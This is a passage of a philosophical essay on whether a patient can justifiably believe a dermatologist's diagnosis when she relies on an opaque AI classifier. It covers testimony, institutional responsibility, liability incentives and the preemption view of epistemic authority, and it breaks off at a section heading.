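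Much of the argument depends on the claim that nobody can take full responsibility for an instrument without understanding how it works. The philosopher Uwe Peters rejects that claim in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024). On Peters's account, "taking responsibility" can mean either fully understanding what goes on inside a system or designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Peters thinks full understanding is more than anyone can demand, but developers can design, monitor and control opaque AI in this way.

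He gives the example of a father whose three-year-old son damages someone's property. The boy's brain is more complex than any existing AI, and his father may have no idea why he did it but is still liable. This shows that people can be responsible for what they cannot explain, but not that they can vouch for it. A father who pays for a neighbour's broken window gives the neighbour no reason to believe the boy's story about who broke it. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her 2024 reply to Peters, where she wrote that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for building tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility.

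Peters's other example, that researchers do not fully understand their own minds, is harder to answer. If taking responsibility required full understanding, nobody, including the researcher, could answer for a researcher's conclusions. Koskinen anticipated this in her 2023 paper, which says that the justification of a scientific claim need not retrace the thoughts that led to it. A chemist might dream of a molecule's structure and then justify the idea with measurements that anyone can inspect. When a claim comes from an opaque classifier, there may be no such separate justification, only a rough reconstruction of what the program did.

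This answer works better for science than for the clinic. Koskinen accepts that in many everyday decisions, unlike in science, people treat someone's opaque judgment as decisive. A dermatologist who says that a mole just looks wrong is making such a judgment, and few patients would ask her for the kind of argument a scientific paper requires. Peters suggests that scientists could often use transparent models instead, but this also helps less in the clinic. The experts he cites found that simple models do about as well as complex ones when the data already consist of meaningful features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, but a photograph of a mole consists of pixels.

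In her reply, Koskinen asks researchers for less than full transparency. On request, someone must be able to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. She denies that explanation programs can do this, because they only reconstruct the classifier's reasons afterwards. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who suspects that a patient has Alzheimer's disease. She points to the amyloid plaques on his brain scan and says that she trained on thousands of such scans and that her past classifications were highly accurate. Peters argues that if this is enough to justify her diagnosis, an opaque classifier could in principle come with the same support: highlighted plaques, details of its training and a record of its accuracy.

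Peters also partly answers Durán and Jongsma's worry that an explanation program's explanation may not match what the classifier did. If the program highlights the border of a mole, testers can cover the border and see whether the classifier's accuracy drops. They can also run several explanation programs and see whether their results agree. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof and that current ones may need much improvement.

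Even a faithful explanation might show the dermatologist only that the label "benign" depended mostly on the mole's border, not why that border is evidence that the mole is benign. She can look at the border and supply a reason herself, but then she is relying on her own judgement. The classifier is useful mainly because it gets some moles right that she would get wrong. For those moles, her own reading of the highlighted features may well suggest the opposite label, in which case she cannot offer it as a reason for the classifier's label.

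Peters argues more broadly that some uncertainty is inevitable. Empirical scientists generalise from incomplete evidence, so they may be wrong even when they do everything properly, and their colleagues still hold them responsible for their conclusions. He infers that uncertainty about what determined an AI system's output need not prevent its developers from taking responsibility. But these are different kinds of uncertainty. A researcher who tested a drug on 500 people cannot be sure that it will help the next one, but she can say how she chose the 500 and what she measured. With an opaque classifier, part of the method is also unknown.

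He is more persuasive when he suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees. A developer who has shown that removing a ruler from the picture does not change the labels can answer for more than a developer who never checked. A patient's entitlement could then grow with how much somebody can answer for. Koskinen would still be right that nobody can answer for everything the classifier does, but it would no longer follow that the patient has nobody to trust.

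### Answering for the test

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. This AI system, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it entered CASP14, a competition to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. It scored above 90 out of 100 on most targets, which counts as close to experimental quality. Nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a given shape. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on such a system without trusting anyone to understand it, as long as tests have convincingly shown that it is reliable in the context where they want to use it, and the researchers who ran those tests are trustworthy.

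Ortmann presents this as a case for reliability over trust, but it keeps an important role for responsible people, who answer for the test instead of the mechanism. A tester can meet the standard in Koskinen's reply, since she can say on request which proteins she used, how she measured the errors and what she left out. This is probably the best answer to Koskinen, because it requires only a kind of understanding that someone can have.

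The restriction to a given context is important, though. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024), in *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, note that AlphaFold often predicts a single shape accurately and with high confidence, but it has blind spots for proteins that can fold in more than one way. A scientist who trusted its predictions for these proteins because it does well on ordinary ones would be going beyond what the testers can answer for. Researchers may not discover such errors quickly. Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that they mostly take the predictions at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, and do experiments only much later.

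AlphaFold2 is also an easy case because predicting a protein's shape involves few value judgments, whereas labelling moles involves several. The most obvious is how suspicious a mole must look before the classifier labels it malignant. The supplier or the clinic can choose this threshold and take responsibility for it. But training also affects which patients bear the remaining errors, and perhaps nobody decided that. If the classifier does worse on dark skin, the testers can answer for this only if they checked for it.

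### What the dermatologist can vouch for

Koskinen and her critics write mainly about scientists who trust other scientists. *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) distinguishes this from the public's trust in experts, which is closer to the patient's situation. The patient cannot read a test report as a scientist could, and he meets only the dermatologist out of all the people behind his diagnosis.

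In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley explains what a patient would lose by relying on a classifier instead of a doctor. Hatherley's example is Brendan, who has a chronic illness and trusts the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. She can have goodwill towards him and an obligation to help him. Hatherley argues that an AI system can have neither, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

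This matters more for the classifier than for a stethoscope because Hatherley expects that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will be obliged to align their judgments with the output. Patients would then depend, through their doctor, on something they cannot trust, and the doctor's own judgment would no longer be decisive. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* (2026) contains a similar warning that health professionals could end up merely passing on what an AI system produces.

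*Intentional machines*, by Georg Starke and colleagues, defends trust in medical AI by pointing to the intentions that people build into it. That seems to mean that patients are trusting the designers, whom most of them will never meet. Hatherley is probably right about the machines themselves, but his argument is more about the value of a relationship than the grounds for a belief. Someone who relies on a well-tested classifier may miss out on a relationship worth having and still have excellent reason to think his mole is harmless.

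Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, connects the relationship more closely to belief. His example is a patient in 2021 who has heard about rare but sometimes fatal side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. The doctor can tell him how often they occur, but he may want to know what the figures mean for him. To answer, she has to explain where the figures come from and use the rest of her medical knowledge to judge how far they apply to him. Although many patients never ask, Funer thinks that her ability and duty to give reasons establish the patient's trust in her authority. Her expertise enables her to give advice, but the advice is legitimate only because of reasons the patient could ask for and discuss.

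The patient with the mole might mention that it began to itch last month. The dermatologist knows that the classifier used only a picture, so she may want to treat the itch as additional evidence of cancer. But if whatever caused the itch also changed the mole's colour, the classifier's output may already reflect that change, and she would be counting the same evidence twice. She could ask a colleague what he had considered, but she cannot find out which features affected the classifier's output, so she does not know how far to adjust its 90%.

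Funer also discusses an argument by the philosopher Alex John London against demanding reasons of this kind. Doctors used aspirin long before they knew much about how it works, and they still know little about how lithium works. Funer accepts that accuracy is often enough, but he thinks some medical decisions, perhaps most, also call for transparency. The lithium example suggests that ignorance of the mechanism matters less when a doctor can find out whether the treatment suits the patient. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can measure how much is in the patient's blood, watch for side effects and change the dose, whereas the dermatologist sends her patient home and may never hear from him again.

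Some philosophers conclude that a doctor in her position does not know that what she says is true. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that opacity can undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even if the system is very reliable. A reliabilist could still allow that the patient can learn from a dermatologist who lacks knowledge, as Lackey's example of the creationist teacher suggests. The problem is more serious for the assurance view, because a speaker who gives her word that something is true presents herself as knowing it.

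Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, call the problem a reliability gap. There is such a gap when neither the doctor nor the patient can independently verify that an AI system is reliable. The patient then has to trust the doctor as a proxy for the system. Buhr and colleagues compare three uses of AI:

- A program for detecting melanoma highlights areas of skin by their level of risk. They describe it as transparent, so the doctor can check its findings against what she sees and explain them to the patient. They think it could even increase the patient's trust in her.
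- A program for Alzheimer's disease predicts from brain scans how the illness will progress, using criteria it has derived itself. The doctor can judge whether a prediction is plausible, but only time will show whether it is accurate.
- A chatbot provides psychotherapy largely without a doctor. She can tell whether its answers are plausible but has no good way to measure whether the therapy works.

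The more opaque and autonomous the system is, the more the patient's trust depends on the doctor, who is usually not an expert on AI. Buhr and colleagues fear that this will overburden the doctor, and they ask whether someone with so much responsibility should have to take a leap of faith.

They may underestimate the gap even in their easiest case. They suggest that the doctor can test how robust a melanoma program is by using it on her own patients. But an ordinary clinic cannot gather enough follow-up results to measure how many melanomas the program misses, however diligent the doctor is. She can reasonably answer for choosing a tested program, using it as intended and noticing its obvious mistakes. If the patient thinks she is also vouching for the program's accuracy, he is relying on a check she could not have made.

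### Treating the doctor and the AI as one agent

One proposal for closing the gap is to treat the dermatologist and the classifier as a single expert. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that an AI system cannot be an expert by itself because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But they argue that if a person makes the system part of her thinking, the two can form a hybrid agent that is an expert, and that the patient should consider trusting this agent. The proposal goes further than measuring how often the pair is right because it offers the patient someone to trust.

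Koskinen examined earlier ideas of this kind and found that none solves her problem. The philosopher Ronald Giere described the Hubble Space Telescope and the people who run it as one system that produces knowledge, but he held only the people responsible. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow that an instrument can become part of an agent, as long as the human part can respond when something goes wrong. But the user of an opaque classifier can respond only to mistakes she can recognise.

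Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor the instrument, because people do not usually monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that they do when it matters. Historians, for example, do not accept recollections without question. She adds that on Clark's own account, a tool becomes part of someone's mind only if the person accepts its output more or less automatically. Careful users of opaque AI do not accept its output that way, and a dermatologist who did would be a worse doctor.

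The hybrid agent therefore gives the patient little that he did not already have. If he asks it why his mole is benign, only the dermatologist can reply, and being part of a hybrid does not help her understand the classifier. The proposal's condition that she must have made the system her own is more useful. Working with a classifier takes skill, such as knowing which kinds of moles its developers never tested it on, and she can learn this skill and answer for how well she uses it. How well this skill protects the patient depends on how often experts catch an AI system's mistakes in practice.

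### Institutions that answer for the AI

A more promising way to relieve the dermatologist is to give institutions part of the responsibility. Koskinen quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who says that knowledge depends on a "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities". In medicine this network includes the regulators who approve devices, the boards that license doctors and the hospital managers who decide what to buy. Hatherley's argument does not rule this out, because he limits it to trust between individuals.

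Institutions can also collect thousands of biopsy results, follow patients for years and withdraw a classifier that performs badly, which no individual doctor can do. Patients can trust the people who run these institutions, in the full sense of the word. An official who approved a classifier without reading the test results would wrong patients who had never heard of the official or the classifier.

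Patients do seem to extend their trust in this way. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025) reports interviews in which good past encounters with healthcare professionals emerged as a precondition for trusting AI. One man, referred to as Benjamin, said he was very satisfied with a hernia operation, a knee replacement and shoulder treatment at three different institutions. The interviewers thought this kind of trust extended to technology as well as staff. A good knee replacement is weak evidence that software for diagnosing prostate cancer is reliable. It is somewhat better evidence if the people who hire the surgeons choose the software just as carefully, but Benjamin would have to find out whether they do.

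Shared responsibility can also leave gaps. Suppose again that the classifier does much worse on dark skin than its overall accuracy suggests. The supplier may have reported the overall figure honestly, the regulator may have checked it, the hospital may have bought an approved product, and the dermatologist may have followed the instructions. Everyone can answer for their own part, yet a dark-skinned patient still gets a label that is less reliable than the dermatologist's own judgment. The institutions' responsibility gives that patient a good reason to believe the label only if somebody had the job of asking whether the tests covered patients like him.

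Peters wants arrangements of this kind for science. Developers and the scientists who use their systems would agree on how to measure performance and record why they consider a system adequate for a particular purpose, and independent auditors would check the results. He thinks developers and scientists have not yet established these arrangements together. Koskinen would add that someone has to trust the auditors' honesty and care too. But an auditor who checks a test can understand everything she is answering for, unlike a developer asked to explain a label.

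### Whether liability gives a reason to believe

Institutions can also compensate people when something goes wrong, but a promise of compensation is not by itself a reason to believe a claim. An airline's promise to pay for lost suitcases does not by itself make a suitcase more likely to arrive. Compensation can make it more reasonable to act on a claim, because it offsets some of the loss if the claim is wrong, but it does not make the claim more probable. For a patient whose melanoma was missed, it may offset little of the loss.

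The prospect of having to pay compensation can make a claim more likely to be true, though, if it leads someone to prevent errors. Suppose the supplier of the mole classifier could prevent 50 missed melanomas a year by spending $1 million on better training pictures, and that compensation averages $200,000 per patient. If every affected patient won compensation, the pictures would save the supplier $10 million. If only one in 20 did, the pictures would save $500,000, and it would be cheaper not to buy them.

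The low figure is plausible. Some patients never learn that a classifier was involved, and others cannot prove that it was at fault, partly because it is opaque. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, allows courts to presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Such a rule gives patients more reason to believe AI-assisted diagnoses if suppliers improve their products because they expect to lose more cases. Making the dermatologist pay for the classifier's errors would probably achieve less, because she cannot retrain it and might order unnecessary biopsies to protect herself.

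A supplier's willingness to accept liability can also be evidence that its product is accurate. Suppose a supplier offers to pay $200,000 for every melanoma its classifier misses. For every 1,000 malignant moles, this would cost $20 million if the classifier missed 10% of them, but only $2 million if it missed 1%. A supplier that knew its product was poor could not afford the offer for long. A low insurance premium is weaker evidence, because it may mean only that few patients sue.

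Incentives can make the classifier more reliable whether or not the patient has heard of them. But he can use them as his own reason for trust only if he knows who would have to pay and how often claims succeed. He can't ask about either if he doesn't know that the clinic uses a classifier.

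## The view that laypeople need evidence of their own

Patients can benefit from an accurate classifier, and from people who answer for it, without knowing that either exists. On the third view, the patient is entitled to believe that his mole is benign only if he also has some reason of his own to think that the dermatologist is right.

### What the patient has to know about the speaker

Fricker (1994) defends a version of this view in *Against Gullibility*. She thinks the non-reductionist policy of believing speakers by default makes listeners too gullible, because people often lie or make honest mistakes.

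For Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is both sincere and competent. She is sincere if she believes what she says, and competent if what she sincerely says on the matter would be true. The hearer needs grounds for thinking she is both, but he doesn't have to investigate her thoroughly. He may take sincerity for granted as long as he stays alert for signs of deceit. He may do the same with competence on everyday matters, such as what the speaker had for breakfast, because people are nearly always right about them. On harder subjects, such as whether a mole is malignant, he needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

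If the dermatologist worked by eye, the patient could probably meet this requirement. Fricker's version of reductionism is milder than the usual one and lets him count the family doctor's referral, which the usual one would not. She thinks it is hopeless to try to justify all one's testimony-based beliefs at once, and asks only that the evidence for trusting a speaker not depend on that speaker's own word.

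The requirement is harder to meet once the dermatologist relies on a classifier. The patient has evidence about her training and care, but if she simply repeats the classifier's label, whether it is correct depends on the program, which that evidence does not cover. Fricker says a hearer should be able to explain why the speaker said what she did, and that his verdict on her trustworthiness usually follows from the explanation. The patient will naturally assume that an expert looked at his mole and recognised it as harmless. If she read the answer off a screen, his explanation is wrong. He has good grounds for trusting her judgment, but she did not use it to assess the mole.

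Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, uses research on lie detection to argue that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, replies that the experiments test whether people can detect lies from behaviour, whereas in everyday life they also use what they know about the speaker and the situation. Whoever is right about lies, a dermatologist who passes on a wrong label usually believes it, so her manner won't show that it is wrong, and the patient has to rely on background knowledge.

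### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Suppose the patient sees another dermatologist, who works without a classifier and wants to remove the mole. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice like the patient might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

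A patient can seldom judge a physician's arguments directly. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a 2022 Cambridge thesis, describes a physician explaining how she chose the drug doses for a cancer treatment. The patient would need her expertise to see whether her reasons support her choice. Goldman suggests that a novice can instead judge indirectly, from how experts argue. If one of two experts rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because they can come from coaching.

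AI weakens this inference further. A doctor can paste a colleague's letter into a chatbot and send back a fluent, point-by-point rebuttal without understanding either letter. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that an expert's authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention. He thinks agreeing with a finished text takes much less thought than writing one. In the comments, Dale Miller objects that once a leading journal has published a paper, it matters much less whether a human wrote it. That is a fair point about journals, but a dermatologist's letter to her patient does not go through peer review.

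A polished document may even be a sign of weaker understanding. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. Experts more often broke tasks down, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to get less of the task done. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that the person who understood most may not produce the most complete report.

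Unrehearsed conversation is better evidence. When the patient mentions that his mole itches, the dermatologist's reply shows what she can work out unaided. But she may understand moles very well and still have accepted the AI's label only because it appeared on the screen.

Agreement from other experts helps only if they would not all make the same mistake. Goldman compares experts who merely follow one another to a guru's disciples, who add nothing to the guru's own authority. For the same reason, a third dermatologist who repeats the same classifier's label adds little to the first one's opinion. The patient would learn more from a dermatologist who examined the mole before seeing any label.

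Appraisals include credentials, which Goldman treats as a sign that established experts found the holder competent in the field's methods and basic facts. He adds that novices who can verify a few experts by their success can infer that the people those experts trained are probably good too. This inference does not cover the classifier, because the dermatologist's teachers trained her and not the program. A certificate from 2005 is evidence that she could recognise melanoma then, but not that the software her clinic bought last spring works or that she knows when to distrust it.

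A regulator's approval is a credential for the software, but it does not show that the dermatologist uses it well. The patient ideally needs evidence of both, and a course in using the classifier could supply some of it. Goldman's definition of expertise leaves room for this, since it includes the ability to answer new questions with external apparatus. But the dermatologist's diploma is little help when she has to choose between two classifiers, because she is then in the novice's position herself. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that people face the same problem with competing AI systems as with competing human experts.

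Goldman illustrates interests and biases with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient could once ask just whether the dermatologist would profit from removing the mole. If the dermatologist uses a classifier, the patient also has to ask who paid to test it and whether the clinic earns money each time it uses the program.

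The people who set the classifier's threshold have interests, though the classifier has none. A supplier that fears lawsuits over missed melanomas may set the threshold so that the classifier labels most of the doubtful moles malignant. Its "benign" labels would then deserve more confidence and its "malignant" labels less. Patients could allow for the supplier's motive if they knew about it, but few would know.

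Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He points out that answers only experts can judge at first often become easy for novices to check later. Most people cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell when it starts working again. Someone who keeps getting such predictions or repairs right probably has expertise.

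Patients have more trouble telling whether a mole was judged correctly, because someone with a missed melanoma may feel as well for some time as someone with a harmless mole. Even an excellent record may come from a different way of working. If the dermatologist earned her reputation over 20 years of judging moles by eye and started using the classifier in January, her record is evidence of how well she does without it. Relying on that record could make a patient too confident or not confident enough, depending on how good the classifier is and how the dermatologist uses it.

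People may also find it hard to divide credit and blame between an expert and an AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants watched an expert scan for a deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, sometimes with help from an AI system. The expert's errors lowered their trust in the expert but had comparatively little effect on their trust in the AI. This was reasonable because the AI's role was to correct the expert. In the clinic, though, the error could come from the classifier, and a patient who saw only the dermatologist might blame her alone.

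### Anderson's public markers

Goldman's evidence is mostly about individual experts. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) looks for signs that anyone with a high school education and web access could use to judge scientists. She wants laypeople to assess scientists' expertise, their honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, a willingness to answer evidence and objections from others who know the field.

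Her warning signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading statistics. Signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data without good reason and repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without replying to them. She imagines an evolution denier who says there are no fossils of transitional species. When a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, the denier merely repeats the claim, and a listener can tell that this is not a reply without knowing any biology.

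Laypeople can use these markers to judge the classifier's supplier. Suppose outside researchers report that the classifier is right about only 72% of moles on dark skin. The supplier could repeat the test, explain what was wrong with the researchers' pictures or warn its customers. If it instead keeps advertising 90% accuracy, a layperson can see that it has not answered the researchers. Trade secrecy might be a good reason to withhold the program's code, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates for different groups of patients.

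The dermatologist's honesty matters too. Anderson's standard covers true statements that are likely to mislead without further explanation. If the dermatologist glanced at the mole and then relied entirely on the classifier, she could mislead the patient by saying, "I've looked at your mole and it's benign."

Anderson tests her criteria on climate change, where laypeople can find surveys of the research and reports by leading scientists. She does not expect them to look beyond the first few results of a web search and the prominent links on those pages. Such a search may not find a validation study of one clinic's software, and there is no public debate about an individual patient's mole. She also advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts agree. The patient can suspend judgment about his diagnosis, but he still has to decide whether to have a biopsy.

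### The objection that this asks too much

Few patients do this kind of research. Non-reductionists object that if people needed such evidence, they would lack justification for most of what they think they know, including nearly everything they have learned about history, geography and medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument from psychology. If people are bad at detecting false testimony, a view that requires them to be good at it implies that they have far less justification than they seem to have.

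Suppose the clinic starts using the classifier on a Tuesday, and the share of correct diagnoses rises from 80% to 90%. A patient who comes on Tuesday has the same evidence about the dermatologist as one who came on Monday. It would be odd if only Monday's patient were entitled to believe the diagnosis, since Tuesday's diagnosis is more likely to be correct.

A defender of the requirement can reply that the patients' evidence always covered more than the dermatologist's eyesight. Patients have long relied on laboratory results without knowing which microscope the laboratory used, because they had reason to think that medical professionals choose and use their instruments competently. The same evidence could cover a classifier if the profession checks classifiers as carefully as other instruments. The requirement seems most plausible in this form. Patients would need to know something about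 how medicine is run, as many do, but that knowledge would give them little support if hospitals adopted AI faster than anyone could test it.

### When AI use is a defeater

Non-reductionists also have to consider what the patient knows, because on their view he loses his entitlement to believe the dermatologist if he learns of a defeater. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that merely stop the hearer from assuming she is trustworthy. The dermatologist's use of a classifier is not by itself strong evidence against her, but it can be a reason to find out more before believing her.

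Goldman gives an example that helps show why. A driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears someone describe the passing cars. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. If the speaker also had an earpiece through which a camera system reported the make and colour of each car, the descriptions could be very accurate, but the driver would need some reason to think that the system works. Learning that the dermatologist relied on a classifier similarly removes one reason for believing her and may supply another.

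Whether the new reason is good enough depends first on whether anyone has validated the classifier. Suppose she repeats every label, and the patient thinks an untested classifier is equally likely to be right 50% or 90% of the time. He should then give its label a 70% chance of being right, less than the 80% she would achieve by eye. Learning that she relied on the classifier is a defeater for him, but good test results would remove that defeater.

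A validated classifier can still be a poor guide to an unfamiliar kind of case. In the earlier example, it does better than the dermatologist on light skin but worse on dark skin. Learning that the dermatologist relied on the classifier, rather than on her own judgment alone, should therefore make a light-skinned patient more confident in the diagnosis and a dark-skinned patient less confident. If the tests included no moles under fingernails, a patient with such a mole is in almost the same position as someone whose doctor used an untested program.

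A patient can still have good reason to trust a diagnosis that the dermatologist has not checked independently. If the classifier outperforms her in tests on similar moles, its label is better evidence than her own opinion. Her own examination matters most when the classifier has not been tested on the patient's kind of mole, because it may then be the only check. But if the patient learns that she falsely said she had examined the mole carefully, he has reason to doubt other things she tells him.

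Defeaters of this kind are awkward for non-reductionists. If only defeaters that the patient knows about count, a clinic can preserve his entitlement by not telling him about the classifier. According to the encyclopedia, some non-reductionists, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require hearers to watch for defeaters. Where people widely know that clinics use AI, that could mean asking about it. The patient would first need to know what to ask, whereas experiments on disclosure test how people respond to the answer.

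### What the patient could ask

The patient could put these questions to the dermatologist in a few minutes:

- Did a computer program help you decide? If not, what he knows about her training applies directly to her diagnosis. If so, he also needs to know about the program. If she isn't sure, she is unlikely to be watching for its mistakes.
- What did you think before you saw its answer? If she can describe her first impression and give a reason for it, she probably formed her own view. If she says only that she agreed with the program, she might have agreed just as readily with the opposite label.
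- Has anyone tested it on people like me? The best answer would be an error rate for similar patients from researchers whom the supplier did not pay. An overall figure is less useful, especially if he has dark skin. "It's approved" shows that a regulator was satisfied, but not which patients the tests covered.
- When did you last overrule it, and who was right? An example that a biopsy confirmed would show that she is willing to disagree with the program, though not that she usually does so at the right times. "Never" could mean that the program is excellent or that she has stopped checking it.
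- What changes should I look out for, and when should I come back? A specific answer gives him a way to notice a mistake later. "Don't worry about it" leaves him relying on a single label.

Her answers to the first four questions are further testimony, and he can check little of it on the spot. Her answer to the fifth could give him a way to gather evidence himself. If she tells him to come back when the mole grows, he can photograph it beside a ruler today and again in three months, then compare the pictures without medical training. But a melanoma could spread in the meantime, so if her other answers were poor, he would have good reason to ask for a biopsy now.

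## Whether deference should replace one's own judgment

Suppose the dermatologist answers the patient's questions well and he decides that he should believe her. He may still be worried, perhaps because his aunt had a similar mole that turned out to be cancer. He could give the worry some weight, or drop it because she knows far more about moles than he does. The dermatologist faces the same choice when the classifier labels a mole "benign" and she thinks it looks malignant.

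Deference means adopting a source's judgment because the source is better placed to judge. Philosophers disagree about what should happen to the reasons a person already had. On the preemption view, the source's judgment replaces those reasons, while on the total-evidence view it is added to them and may outweigh them.

### The preemption view

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the best-known defence of preemption, modelling it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates its main claim that an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces one's other relevant reasons. Someone is an authority for the patient if the patient conscientiously judges that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by trying to work it out himself.

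An authority's belief gives a person reason to share it, whatever the belief is. Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite. Baril also reports that Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. This makes some sense, as a nurse with a good thermometer doesn't adjust its reading because the patient's forehead felt cool.

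### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be authorities in a functional sense. As Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues summarise the case in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), people know less than the system, cannot see how it works and defer to it, much as they do with human authorities. Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), agrees that some systems might qualify, as long as authority requires being reliable and better placed to know, but not having beliefs or intending to communicate them. Lange adds that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, and treats this as a reason to reject theories on which authorities must have beliefs. This argument is weak because a defender of those theories can reply that the systems only resemble authorities.

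In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that large language models cannot be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. The philosophers who proposed treating a doctor and an AI system as one hybrid expert allow AI only weak authority, and only in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's bioethics institute (IBME).

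Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, doubt that AI has to be classed as either a "scientific instrument" or an "expert". They say that the usual comparison with human experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. The mole classifier fits both descriptions to some extent. Like a thermometer, it cannot answer questions, but it gives a diagnosis, which a patient would normally get from an expert.

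The philosopher Andreas Wolkenstein, whom Lange names as one of the few to have applied this debate to AI, thinks that difference may explain some of the distrust of medical black boxes. A doctor interprets a blood test result, whereas an algorithm's diagnosis can look final. People may fear having to let it replace everything they believed before, which conflicts with the ideal of patients deciding for themselves. Wolkenstein offers no survey evidence that people have this fear. He argues that preemption is the wrong response to authorities, and that the fear therefore does not justify distrusting the algorithms. He still recommends a "healthy" mistrust that grows with the stakes, and says a second algorithm could do some of the checking.

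His argument reassures patients only if clinics agree with him. He mentions that shortages of time and money could leave no room to challenge an algorithm, and a patient at such a clinic has reason to worry even if every philosopher rejects preemption.

Whether the classifier's output should replace the dermatologist's own reasons or be added to them depends more on how often the classifier is right when the dermatologist is wrong than on whether it counts as an "authority".

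### The track-record argument

Zagzebski takes her main argument for preemption from Raz. If a source is right more often than I am, I do best by following it every time. Any compromise in which I sometimes follow my own opinion instead will make me right less often.

The invented figures for the clinic show how this works. The classifier is right about 90% of moles and the dermatologist about 80%. Assume that their errors are independent, so that the classifier is no more likely to fail on the moles she misjudges than on any others. Among 1,000 moles, they would do as follows:

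| | Dermatologist right | Dermatologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 720 | 180 |
| Classifier wrong | 80 | 20 |

The dermatologist and the classifier disagree on 260 moles, and the classifier is correct on 180 of these, or about 69%. If she always adopts its label, she reports 900 correct diagnoses. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 130 of the 260 right on average, and her total falls to 850.

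The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that believers have a third option, to suspend judgment. Suppose the dermatologist does this whenever she and the classifier disagree, and sends those 260 patients for a biopsy. She then diagnoses the other 740 moles and is wrong about 20 of them, or 2.7%, compared with 10% if she adopts every label. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgment too, and that one should then do the same. But a classifier with only two labels cannot suspend judgment. Even if it also reported its uncertainty, its estimate would not take into account that a dermatologist had examined the mole and disagreed. Zagzebski also concedes that someone who minds false beliefs more than missing true ones may reasonably suspend judgment more often, which seems to describe a doctor looking for melanoma.

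Preemption makes the dermatologist's confidence less accurate. In the same figures, she and the classifier are both right in 720 of the 740 cases where they agree, or 97%. When they disagree, the classifier's label has a 69% chance of being right. If she discards her own opinion, she will be 90% confident in both situations, which is correct on average but too low when they agree and much too high when they disagree. A patient with a 31% chance of cancer might well want a biopsy that a patient with a 3% chance would refuse.

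Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) similarly argues that preemption gives bad results when a person already agrees with the authority, since it requires them to discard good reasons for a belief they still hold. Preemptionists worry about counting the same reason twice. For example, if she and the classifier both reacted to the mole's smooth border, her agreement adds less than the 97% suggests. That is a good reason to give her opinion less weight, but not to ignore it.

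### When the dermatologist is sure

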